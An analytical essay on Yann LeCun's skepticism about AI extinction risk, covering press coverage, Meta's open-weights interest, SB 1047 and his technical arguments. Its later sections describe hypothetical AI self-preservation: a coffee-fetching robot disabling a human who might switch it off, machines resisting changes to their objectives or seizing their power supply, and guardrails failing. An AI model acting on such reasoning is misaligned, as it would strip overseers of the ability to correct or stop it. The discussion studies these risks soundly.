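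### The missing count

None of these studies measures LeCun's share of the skeptics quoted in extinction stories, and no other published count appears to. The label "designated skeptic" plausibly describes his role in some prominent articles, but it isn't based on a count.

A proper test would start with extinction stories, whether or not they mention LeCun. Researchers would search for articles published from 30 May 2023 onward that mention AI together with terms such as "extinction", "existential risk" and "wipe out humanity". They would then read the results, as Horváthová did, and exclude passing references by keeping only articles that discuss the death of all humans in the headline, the opening or at least two paragraphs.

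Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, offer a good model for finding the articles. They searched GDELT, a large database of online news, for AI coverage in six countries and used a list from the research project Media Cloud to remove press releases and news aggregators. But they could retrieve only 31,252 of 178,172 articles, partly because of paywalls. The new study would also need a subscription archive, or it could miss outlets such as the Financial Times.

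Duplicate articles also affect the counts. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near-complete copies from the 15,539 articles they first retrieved. The new study should report totals with and without such copies, and treat rewritten stories, such as those that followed the BBC's June interview, as retellings.

For every person an article quotes or paraphrases, coders would record the following.

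| What to record | Categories | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| View of extinction risk | Warns, doubts, mixed, none given | Identifies skeptics by their words, not their reputation |
| Reason for doubt | Engineering, low probability, present harms, company motives | Separates LeCun from skeptics with other arguments |
| Origin of the words | Interview, public event, social media, another outlet | Separates new reporting from reuse |
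| Place in the article | Main speaker, reply to a warning, brief mention | Shows who supplies the opposing view |
| Jobs named | Every employer in the article | Avoids forcing LeCun into either business or science |

Two people should code the same articles independently, with names hidden while they judge each speaker's view, so that LeCun's reputation does not influence their judgments. Agreement should reach at least 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the German study, agreement on the type of expert fell below that level, and Lüders and colleagues treated those results as tentative.

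The comparison group should include every skeptic in the sample, among them Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Arvind Narayanan, Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru. A second comparison should use AI stories unrelated to extinction. If LeCun is equally prominent there, reporters may simply like quoting him about AI. The researchers should also report how many extinction stories quote no skeptic, since even a large LeCun share of the skeptical quotations would mean less if most stories had none.

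If LeCun made 15% of the appearances by skeptics and the runner-up made 8%, a sample of 400 appearances would be enough to distinguish them. The usual margin of error for LeCun's share would be about 3.5 percentage points either way, though the true margin would be wider if several articles covered the same event.

The clearest test is to count quotations in stories where a reporter had to find someone to answer a warning, leaving out interviews with LeCun and reports of his own events. If he is the designated skeptic about extinction, he should lead every other skeptic in those stories by more than the margin of error, and his share of quotations should be higher there than in other AI news. The claim would be wrong if another skeptic matched him, or if his lead disappeared once the researchers removed the retellings. If he led by the same margin in every kind of AI story, he would be a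 favorite source but not a designated skeptic.

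## Whether reports disclosed his job at Meta and its open-weights strategy

Reporters nearly always said that LeCun worked for Meta but rarely explained what Meta stood to gain if readers believed him. In eleven reports published between June 2023 and October 2024, every writer gave his job at the company, and four described its practice of releasing models with open weights. Only one, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, suggested that this practice might be connected to LeCun's opinions.

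### Why Meta had a stake in the answer

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, at first only to selected researchers for non-commercial use. The weights soon leaked online, and two US senators wrote to ask whether the company had been irresponsible, as Kahn reported that June. In July Meta released Llama 2, which Fast Company Middle East described as free for research and commercial use. Meta called it open source. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of the term, disagreed because Meta restricted how people could use the model, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

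Most leading AI companies keep their weights private because rivals could otherwise copy and adapt their main product. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it had less to lose by releasing its weights. "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue," Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Meta also expected to gain from releasing its models openly. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes the essay that Zuckerberg published with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by releasing its server and data center designs, because suppliers then standardized on them. He also wrote that outside developers had improved Meta's free software tools. Meta reaches most of its users through phones that Apple and other companies control, and Zuckerberg presumably did not want to depend on a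 competitor's AI in the same way. GZERO Media wrote that Meta wanted to attract talent, publicity and investors in early 2023, when OpenAI was getting most of the attention.

Rules meant to prevent AI from causing extinction would threaten Meta's open-weights strategy more than the strategy of a company that keeps its weights private. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, add a filter or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't do any of this to their copies. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, which can easily remove its safety guardrails. A government that thought such a model might help to kill everyone would have good reason to forbid its release. If the danger is negligible, that reason disappears, and Meta can go on publishing its models.

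LeCun himself connected Meta's open releases to the question of extinction risk in TIME's 2023 interview. The magazine asked about critics of the releases, including a Stanford researcher who had compared them to leaving a grenade in a grocery store. He answered that open AI, like the printing press, would do far more good than harm. He conceded that anyone who thinks the risks are existential would see no trade-off to make, but said current systems posed "certainly no existential risk". His defense of Meta's releases therefore depended on the extinction risk from those models being very small.

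Persuading lawmakers that AI extinction was a fantasy would have removed only one argument against Meta's open-weights strategy. Governments could still have restricted open weights to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Meta's position later became more guarded, so a reporter who described the company as firmly committed to open weights would have been right in 2024 but out of date a year later. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta mixed open and proprietary releases over the following year. On 10 August 2026, Meta released a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop and said it would also publish the weights of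 Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

### The exchange of October 2023

In October 2023 LeCun criticized Meta's rivals over their commercial interests. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported his warning that regulating AI research could lead to "regulatory capture" under the guise of safety. Regulatory capture is when a regulator serves the companies it oversees. LeCun meant that big companies welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

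On 29 October, three days before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, the physicist Max Tegmark posted on X that he would love to hear LeCun "make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for recognizing that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone".

LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying", and accused them of trying to capture the regulation of the industry. DailyAI reproduced the posts, in which he also told Tegmark that "you, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He wrote that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe.

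Andrew Ng then went further, telling the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". VentureBeat reported that Ng said Big Tech was "lying" about some of the risks. On 31 October LeCun responded that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was open-sourcing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk".

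He soon qualified this. "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," he wrote, and said he thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk". He thought they were wrong, and that an unwarranted superiority complex led them to trust themselves, but not the public, with powerful AI. He also believed they were mistaken to expect superhuman AI to arrive soon and to behave like current LLMs.

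The qualification weakened LeCun's charge, made two days earlier, that three executives were trying to capture a regulator. An executive who truly fears extinction may support rules that happen to help his company, but that is different from regulatory capture. LeCun's joke about Meta had a similar weakness, because he offered the company's open releases as a sign of its honesty when they also gave Meta a reason to want people to think the risk was small.

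Hinton offered his departure from Google as evidence against Ng's theory, saying he had left "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". He later said he had left because of his age. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models. Hinton replied sarcastically to another of LeCun's posts that people should "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". On 1 November LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine, but that "what we are opposed to" was regulating research and development, particularly through limits on computing power. It is unclear whether "we" meant Meta or the researchers who agreed with him.

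CNBC asked Hassabis about LeCun's charge of regulatory capture, and NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* carried its report. Hassabis denied the charge, said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and argued that governments should discuss superintelligence well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". CNBC reported that Meta was one of the largest companies releasing open models, but did not suggest that this might influence LeCun's opinion. It also misreported one of his posts as saying that the heads of the laboratories were giving fuel to critics who wanted to ban advanced AI. LeCun had said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to lobbyists against open research.

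Futurism told its readers less about Meta. In *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, Tangermann called LeCun a "Meta executive" and his warning "a pertinent point". The article quoted his plea that AI platforms should be "open source and freely available" but didn't mention that Meta already released its models that way. Readers could easily have taken his warning for an insider's criticism of big companies in general and missed that he was also defending his own company's strategy.

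### SB 1047

The connection between LeCun's views and Meta's interests was clearest in 2024, when California considered State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, headed by Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement the year before. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

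The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" against "critical harms", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. California's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules, with penalties including fines of up to 10% of the cost of training the model. The plan would also have had to cover versions of the model that other people fine-tuned. Meta trained Llama to refuse requests for help with making bombs, but it could not stop someone from downloading the model and training the refusals away. Understanding AI pointed out that Meta might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

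The bill would not have covered any of Meta's existing models. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The largest Llama 3.1 model had used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 38% of that. But each generation of models used far more computing than the last, so Meta's next one could well have exceeded the threshold.

Meta opposed the bill openly. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing. LeCun was also campaigning against it. A Benzinga article that covered Meta's criticism also reported that he had posted a clip of Hendrycks and called the person behind the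 bill an "apocalyptic cult guru".

LeCun came close to discussing his employer's stake in a remark quoted by Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. Without open-source AI, he wrote, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." He had a point, because Meta could pay for lawyers and safety tests, while many start-ups depended on free models they could not afford to build. But Meta stood to lose the freedom to publish its largest models.

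Organizations other than Meta also made LeCun's argument about open source. Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which develop or share open models, and warned that SB 1047 could harm the open-source community. Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, also mobilized against the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), so protecting open weights can't have been the only reason for opposing it.

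Bengio and Hinton supported the bill. Bengio (2024) called it "a bare minimum" and wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, and Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun responded a day later that many supporters had a "distorted view" of AI, caused partly by "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

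VentureBeat's September 2024 report on that clash identified LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist. It listed the bill's opponents as politicians, venture capitalists and "several major tech companies", but did not name Meta. The omission mattered because LeCun had criticized the signers' judgment of their employers. He was supporting his own employer's position on the bill, while the signers who still worked at OpenAI or Google were contradicting theirs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

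### What eleven reports told their readers

Journalists' codes call for disclosing more than a source's job title. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, which many American reporters follow, reporters should identify sources clearly so the public can judge their reliability and motives. In its 2019 editorial guidelines, the BBC warned staff not to assume that academics and other outside contributors are unbiased, and asked them to give the audience relevant information about contributors' affiliations and funding. In a story about whether AI is too dangerous to release, relevant information about LeCun includes Meta's open-weights strategy.

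A report can disclose LeCun's interest at four levels of detail. It can name his job at Meta, add that Meta releases open weights, connect that strategy to his view of risk, and finally ask him about the connection and print his answer. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) disclosed only his job. Its headline called him "Meta's AI boss", and its reporter asked Meta for comment, but the article did not mention open models.

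The table lists eleven reports that one author read and graded on these four levels. The reports are an illustrative sample, so the totals are not an estimate for the press as a whole.

| Report | Names his Meta job | Mentions Meta's open weights | Connects them to his view of risk | Puts the connection to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, June 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through his view of regulation | No |
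| Taylor, June 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| TIME, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only in LeCun's answer | Not directly, but he volunteered that Meta affects his opinion |
| Business Insider, October 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| VentureBeat, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only in LeCun's post | No |
| NBC Chicago, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DailyAI, November 2023 | Yes | Only in LeCun's post, which does not name Meta | No | No |
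| Tangermann, November 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lovely, August 2024 | Yes | No, but reports that Meta opposed SB 1047 | No | No |
| VentureBeat, September 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 80 Level, October 2024 | Yes | No | No, but alleges a general financial interest in AI | No |

In Fortune, Kahn reported LeCun's claim that companies wanted licensing rules to suppress open-source competitors, then wrote that it was "probably no coincidence" that Meta had "planted its flag firmly in the open-source camp". The next day, also in Fortune, his colleague Taylor quoted LeCun's objection to keeping research "under lock and key" but did not mention Meta's models.

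TIME came closest to getting LeCun to say whether his job affected his view of extinction risk. Its interviewer asked whether having been right about neural networks made him more confident in his current opinions. "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent," he said, adding that the job also let him see people's real motives, which were not the ones outsiders imagined. He was probably talking about the company in general, since he went on to defend the ethics of working there. The printed interview, which TIME had condensed, has no follow-up question connecting his job to his view of extinction. TIME interviewed him again in January 2024 and covered both Meta's open-source approach and existential risk.

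80 Level, which covers video games and digital art, was much blunter than Kahn when it reported LeCun's "complete BS" remark to the Wall Street Journal in October 2024. It said that he had "a vested financial interest in the advancement of AI" and that the conflict of interest was "too apparent to ignore". But its account was less informative than Kahn's. Altman also has a financial interest in the advancement of AI, yet he has said that the worst outcome would be "lights-out for all of us", so that interest can't explain why the two men disagree. Meta's open-weights strategy might, but 80 Level did not mention it.

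Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*, which covered the same Wall Street Journal interview, introduced LeCun as "a professor at New York University and senior researcher at Meta". Putting the professorship first makes him sound more independent, but this did little harm because Meta appeared in the same sentence and in the line under the headline. The usual failing in these reports was to disclose only his job title. Many readers know Meta as the owner of Facebook and Instagram and would not guess that limits on publishing AI models could affect it.

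### How much weight the interest deserves

News reports often gave LeCun's verdict and little of his reasoning. A reader told only that a Turing Award winner finds the danger "preposterous" has to decide whether to trust him, and his employer's interest is relevant to that decision. His job at Meta does not make his argument wrong, and if he reasons badly about whether intelligent machines would want power, a reader who sees the reasoning can find the mistake without knowing where he works.

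There is good evidence that LeCun was not simply repeating a company line. In 2019, more than three years before the first LLaMA model, he was already telling interviewers that the smartest AI had less common sense than a house cat. He also helped create the strategy that later looked like his motive. According to GZERO Media, Zuckerberg "agreed with LeCun" about releasing LLaMA, and Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for TIME, credited Meta's commitment to open source to his "spiritual leadership". His opinions may have shaped Meta's strategy more than the reverse. This makes him look more sincere, though it also gave him a personal reason, beyond his salary, to want the releases to prove safe.

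LeCun kept promoting open models after he left Meta. In a 2026 talk at the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he described Project Tapestry, a plan for partners around the world to train a shared model while each keeps control of its own data. By then he had a different commercial interest, in AMI Labs, but he no longer had a Meta salary as a reason to support open models.

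LeCun also contradicted Meta in public about LLMs. According to Kahn, he predicted their demise at Meta's Paris press event a week after Zuckerberg told employees that the company would put generative AI "into every single one of our products". The prediction shows that LeCun was willing to embarrass his employer, but it is weaker evidence that he was independent of Meta on extinction risk. If LLMs are a dead end, then publishing their weights can hardly endanger humanity, so his criticism of Meta's technology also supported Meta's case for releasing it.

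In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Zuckerberg made a similar argument in his 2024 essay, and it suited Meta. But Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, also argued that open weights would help smaller companies compete. She had no stake in Llama, so her agreement is a good reason not to dismiss LeCun's political argument as Meta's propaganda.

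LeCun probably meant what he said, but reporters should still have disclosed Meta's interest. They could have done so without accusing him of anything, by writing that Meta gives away its AI models and opposes rules that might prevent this. Experiments on disclosure address how readers react to such a sentence.

### Whether laboratory heads faced the same test

The heads of the companies that warned of extinction had interests too, and reporters sometimes examined theirs more closely than LeCun's. In the best example, CNBC asked Hassabis to answer the charge that Google DeepMind was using fear to shape regulation, and printed his denial. It asked only Meta for comment in LeCun's case, and the company was not immediately available.

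Kahn's newsletter pointed out Meta's interest, but it also summarized Marc Andreessen's division of people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from the economic historian Bruce Yandle. Baptists want a ban for moral reasons, while bootleggers want one because it would keep out competitors. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quoted Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, who thought people worried about extinction might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Tan had an interest as well, because Y Combinator invests in start-ups, which would suffer most from costly rules.

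Business Insider gave the people who warned of extinction the same minimal disclosure it gave LeCun. It identified Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as chief executives who had signed the extinction statement, but it did not discuss what their companies might gain from regulation.

The interests of these executives are less clear than Meta's. Saying that AI could end humanity may impress investors and encourage rules that keep out competitors, but it may also bring rules that slow the company giving the warning. SB 1047 was a partial test of whether OpenAI and Google wanted strict regulation as a barrier against smaller rivals. If they did, they might have been expected to welcome a bill that its opponents said would devastate open source, but they fought it. Anthropic first asked for major changes and, after Wiener amended the bill, said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

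This counts against the simplest version of LeCun's charge but does not disprove it. A company could favor a national licensing system that suits it and still oppose lawsuits by one state. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. Lovely concluded more harshly that the companies wanted regulation "until someone tries to regulate them".

The suspicion that regulation would favor large AI companies has lasted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Reporters have also looked for self-interest among opponents of regulation, as in Lazzaro's *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’* (2023).

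News outlets can also leave out the interests of guest writers. In August 2024 Fortune published an essay against SB 1047 by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher. According to Lovely, Fortune did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm leading the campaign against the bill, had recently backed her billion-dollar start-up.

LeCun himself thinks people should take such interests into account. Angelo (2026) reported in May that LeCun, discussing warnings that AI would destroy jobs, said "Don't listen to CEOs" because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. By the same reasoning, readers in 2023 needed to know that his employer had an interest in releasing its models freely.

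## LeCun's argument in his papers, lectures and debates

The technical core of LeCun's argument about AI danger is a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which proposes a machine that learns and plans somewhat as animals do. He added an explicit account of safety in two lectures, both called *Objective-Driven AI*, at MIT in July 2023 (LeCun, 2023) and at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024). He had argued about the danger on Facebook in 2019 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

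Across these texts he makes five claims:

1. LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence.
2. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
3. Engineers can make a machine controllable by building objectives into it, including objectives for safety.
4. Safety will come through gradual engineering, as it did with aircraft.
5. Wide access to AI is safer than control by a few companies.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The claim about LLMs is mostly about timing, because LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. His Harvard slides read, "We should welcome that not fear it." If he is right about LLMs, the danger is further off, but the machines he wants to build instead would still pose it. His case against extinction risk therefore depends mainly on his claims about dominance, control and gradual engineering.

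### Why LeCun expects language models to fall short

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on the text so far. LeCun thinks such a system lacks most of what people know about the world, because nobody wrote it down. At Harvard he compared the data used to train an LLM with what a small child takes in through sight. The LLM had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or roughly 50 times as much data as the LLM's training text.

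The comparison shows how little information about the world an LLM gets from text, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the rest. Much of what the eye receives is repetitive, and children born blind still acquire common sense.

LeCun also gave both audiences a short mathematical argument. Let *e* be the probability that the next token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If *e* is the same for every token, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

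P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that auto-regressive LLMs "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is right, but real errors are not independent. Suppose one answer in ten has mistakes in 10% of its tokens and the other nine are perfect. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are correct.

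An LLM can also correct many of its errors. If it fixes a slip in a calculation a few lines later, the slip never took the answer outside the correct set. The value of *e* should therefore count only mistakes from which the model does not recover, and their rate can be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes. If *e* were 0.01%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 90% of the time.

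Checking a model's output helps even when the model can't find its own mistakes. At the same 1% error rate, a system that could check only the finished answer to a 1,000-token task would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If a reliable checker could test each block of 100 tokens, the system would need on average fewer than three attempts per block and about 2,700 tokens in all. Such a checker is hard to build because many questions have no quick test for a right answer.

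LeCun accepts part of this reply. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he noted that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so a system can rate its own output. He also described systems that generate many answers and use a second network to choose the best. He said these are "no longer pure LLMs" and called their search "very primitive".

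Such systems can do very precise work. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with search and a proof checker, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so each solution is the kind of long, exact output that seems impossible under the formula. In his 2023 slides LeCun had listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things LLMs were not good at, and the list has proved a poor guide to what engineers could build on top of them.

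LeCun's broader claim, that LLMs will not reach human level, is harder to settle. He can answer that the successful systems added the search and checking he said were missing. That is a fair point about pure LLMs, but it makes his claim much less reassuring, because companies are not limited to pure LLMs. His favorite examples of what machines lack are physical, such as a ten-year-old's ability to clear the dinner table without practice, and success in mathematics has no bearing on those.

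How far LLMs can go matters for safety because LeCun considers them "intrinsically unsafe", as he wrote in a February 2026 post that the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He argued that they have no objectives and merely imitate the people whose text they trained on. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a commentary on his MIT lecture, reasonably concluded that he agrees with many safety researchers that LLMs are uncontrollable but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. That view becomes less reassuring if LLM-based systems keep getting more capable.

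### World models and objective-driven AI

LeCun's alternative is objective-driven AI, a design in which a machine acts only by planning to minimize objectives that its designers have set. At Meta he called the goal advanced machine intelligence, or AMI, and he told a Paris audience that he pronounced it like the French word for "friend", in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

The 2022 paper divides the machine into modules. Russell's example against LeCun, a robot that has to fetch coffee, can illustrate what each module does.

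- Perception takes in signals from cameras and other sensors and estimates the current state of the world, such as where the cup and the people are.
- The world model predicts how that state will change if the robot takes a given action. It also fills in what the sensors miss.
- The cost module gives each state a single number for how bad it is. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and contains the machine's basic drives. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives not wasting energy as an example. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
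- The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs, which the critic uses for training.

Another module, the configurator, sets up the others for the task at hand. It is supposed to break a big task into smaller goals, but LeCun left open how it would learn to do this and called it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

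LeCun expects the world model to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades. An LLM can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. His solution is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts the present and the future into abstract summaries and predicts one summary from the other. He told Manyika that science does something similar. The gas law PV = nRT predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules.

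Leaving out detail makes prediction possible, but it could also hide a danger. If the robot's summary of a kitchen omits a wet patch on the floor, no safety rule based on that summary can account for the patch.

To act, the machine estimates the current state, proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the results and adds up their costs. It revises the sequence until it can't find one with a lower total cost, then carries out the first step and starts again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function.

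### A planning example with a guardrail

In the lectures LeCun divided the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which penalize plans predicted to break a safety condition. For a planned sequence of actions *a*, the total can be written as

F(a) = T(a) + w₁G₁(a) + w₂G₂(a) + …

Here *T* is the predicted task cost, each *G* is a predicted guardrail cost, and each *w* is the weight given to that guardrail. The actor chooses the sequence with the lowest total.

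Suppose the coffee robot has two routes. The short one takes 20 seconds and passes a toddler on the kitchen floor, with a 4% chance of spilling hot coffee on the child. The long one takes 35 seconds and avoids the kitchen. The task cost is the time in seconds, and the guardrail cost is the predicted chance of injury in percentage points, with a weight of 10.

| Situation | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
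|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 20 | 35 | Short |
| Guardrail works | 20 + 10 × 4 = 60 | 35 + 10 × 0 = 35 | Long |
| World model wrongly predicts a 1% risk | 20 + 10 × 1 = 30 | 35 + 10 × 0 = 35 | Short |
| Guardrail counts collisions but not spills | 20 + 10 × 0 = 20 | 35 + 10 × 0 = 35 | Short |

The guardrail changes the robot's choice, as LeCun wants. In the last two rows, the robot goes back to the dangerous route while still minimizing its total cost as designed. It underestimates the danger in one case, and in the other it predicts the spill correctly but its designers forgot to count spills as harm.

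The weight also matters. The short route saves 15 seconds and adds 4 points of risk, so the robot takes it at any weight below 3.75, even when the prediction and the guardrail are both right. A weighted guardrail therefore permits a risk of harm when the time saved is large enough. In a February 2026 post, LeCun promised a stricter system, one that "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints" by construction. An absolute limit, such as rejecting any plan with a predicted risk above 2%, would fit that description better. It would still allow the short route in the last two rows, where the calculated risk is 1% and zero.

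LeCun knows that predictions can fail. He suggested that a machine could plan for the worst plausible outcome instead of the average one. This would save the toddler if a 4% risk counted as plausible in its world model. But his MIT slides listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

The guarantee in the 2022 paper has another gap. Planning is slow, so LeCun also gave the machine a fast mode, in which it learns to imitate its earlier plans and then acts by reflex. In this mode it chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. A robot moving by reflex would avoid the toddler only if it had learned to do so from its earlier plans, because nothing would check the guardrail then.

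### Russell on self-preservation

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because evolution gave humans both. Intelligence, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They also argued that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve.

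LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to gain power and stay switched on. Russell had summarized it by saying that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and it is also the idea behind Hinton's "nightmare scenario".

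In the thread he offered a minimal mathematical version. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human acts with probability *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though the robot was given no fear or hatred.

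LeCun replied that only "unbelievably stupid" people would build such a machine without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. He is right about Russell's example. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, the robot's reward for pressing falls to 1 − *c*, and it leaves the human alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*, which any penalty above 1 guarantees.

But the penalty covers only that button. The robot could also lock the door or hide the off switch, and its designers would have to anticipate each such workaround. Zador argued that killing people was rarely the best plan, since an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to prevent.

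LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a single errand but not of a job that never ends, such as running a power grid. He thought that drives that arise as a means to a goal are much weaker than built-in ones, and gave orangutans as an example of intelligent animals that do not try to dominate. That is some evidence about apes, but a machine that searches systematically for the best plan may behave differently.

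LeCun's best answer was that people could correct a machine's objectives when problems appeared. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier after finding that this encouraged clickbait. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since a company with many clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun found it unremarkable because the company had noticed the mistake and fixed it.

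By the end they agreed on much. LeCun accepted that designers can't predict all the consequences of an objective, so they must be able to change it. They still disagreed about whether people might accidentally build a powerful machine whose objectives they could not change. Instrumental convergence is a reason to worry that they might, because a machine planning to achieve its present objective will usually do worse at it if someone replaces that objective.

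Bengio, who moderated, suggested that a 99.9% probability of solving the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. The figure was Bengio's illustration, not LeCun's estimate. If failure killed everyone alive, the remaining 0.1% would amount to about eight million expected deaths, so even a very confident optimist could have reason to support safety research. A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, found the exchange confused. Russell had shown that seeking power can be a machine's best plan, and LeCun had shown that it need not be, but the review thought both sides should have discussed how probable it is.

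### Byrnes on the built-in cost

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on the safety of brain-like AI, examined LeCun's design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He argued that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost, the fixed part that is supposed to make the machine safe, though he did not object to the modules themselves.

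The 2022 paper suggests that the machine could feel something like hunger when its battery runs low, pain when it suffers damage, and curiosity about new situations. It could also find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes argued that the first three create the problem Russell described. A machine that dislikes a low battery and predicts that people may not recharge it has a reason to get control of its own power supply.

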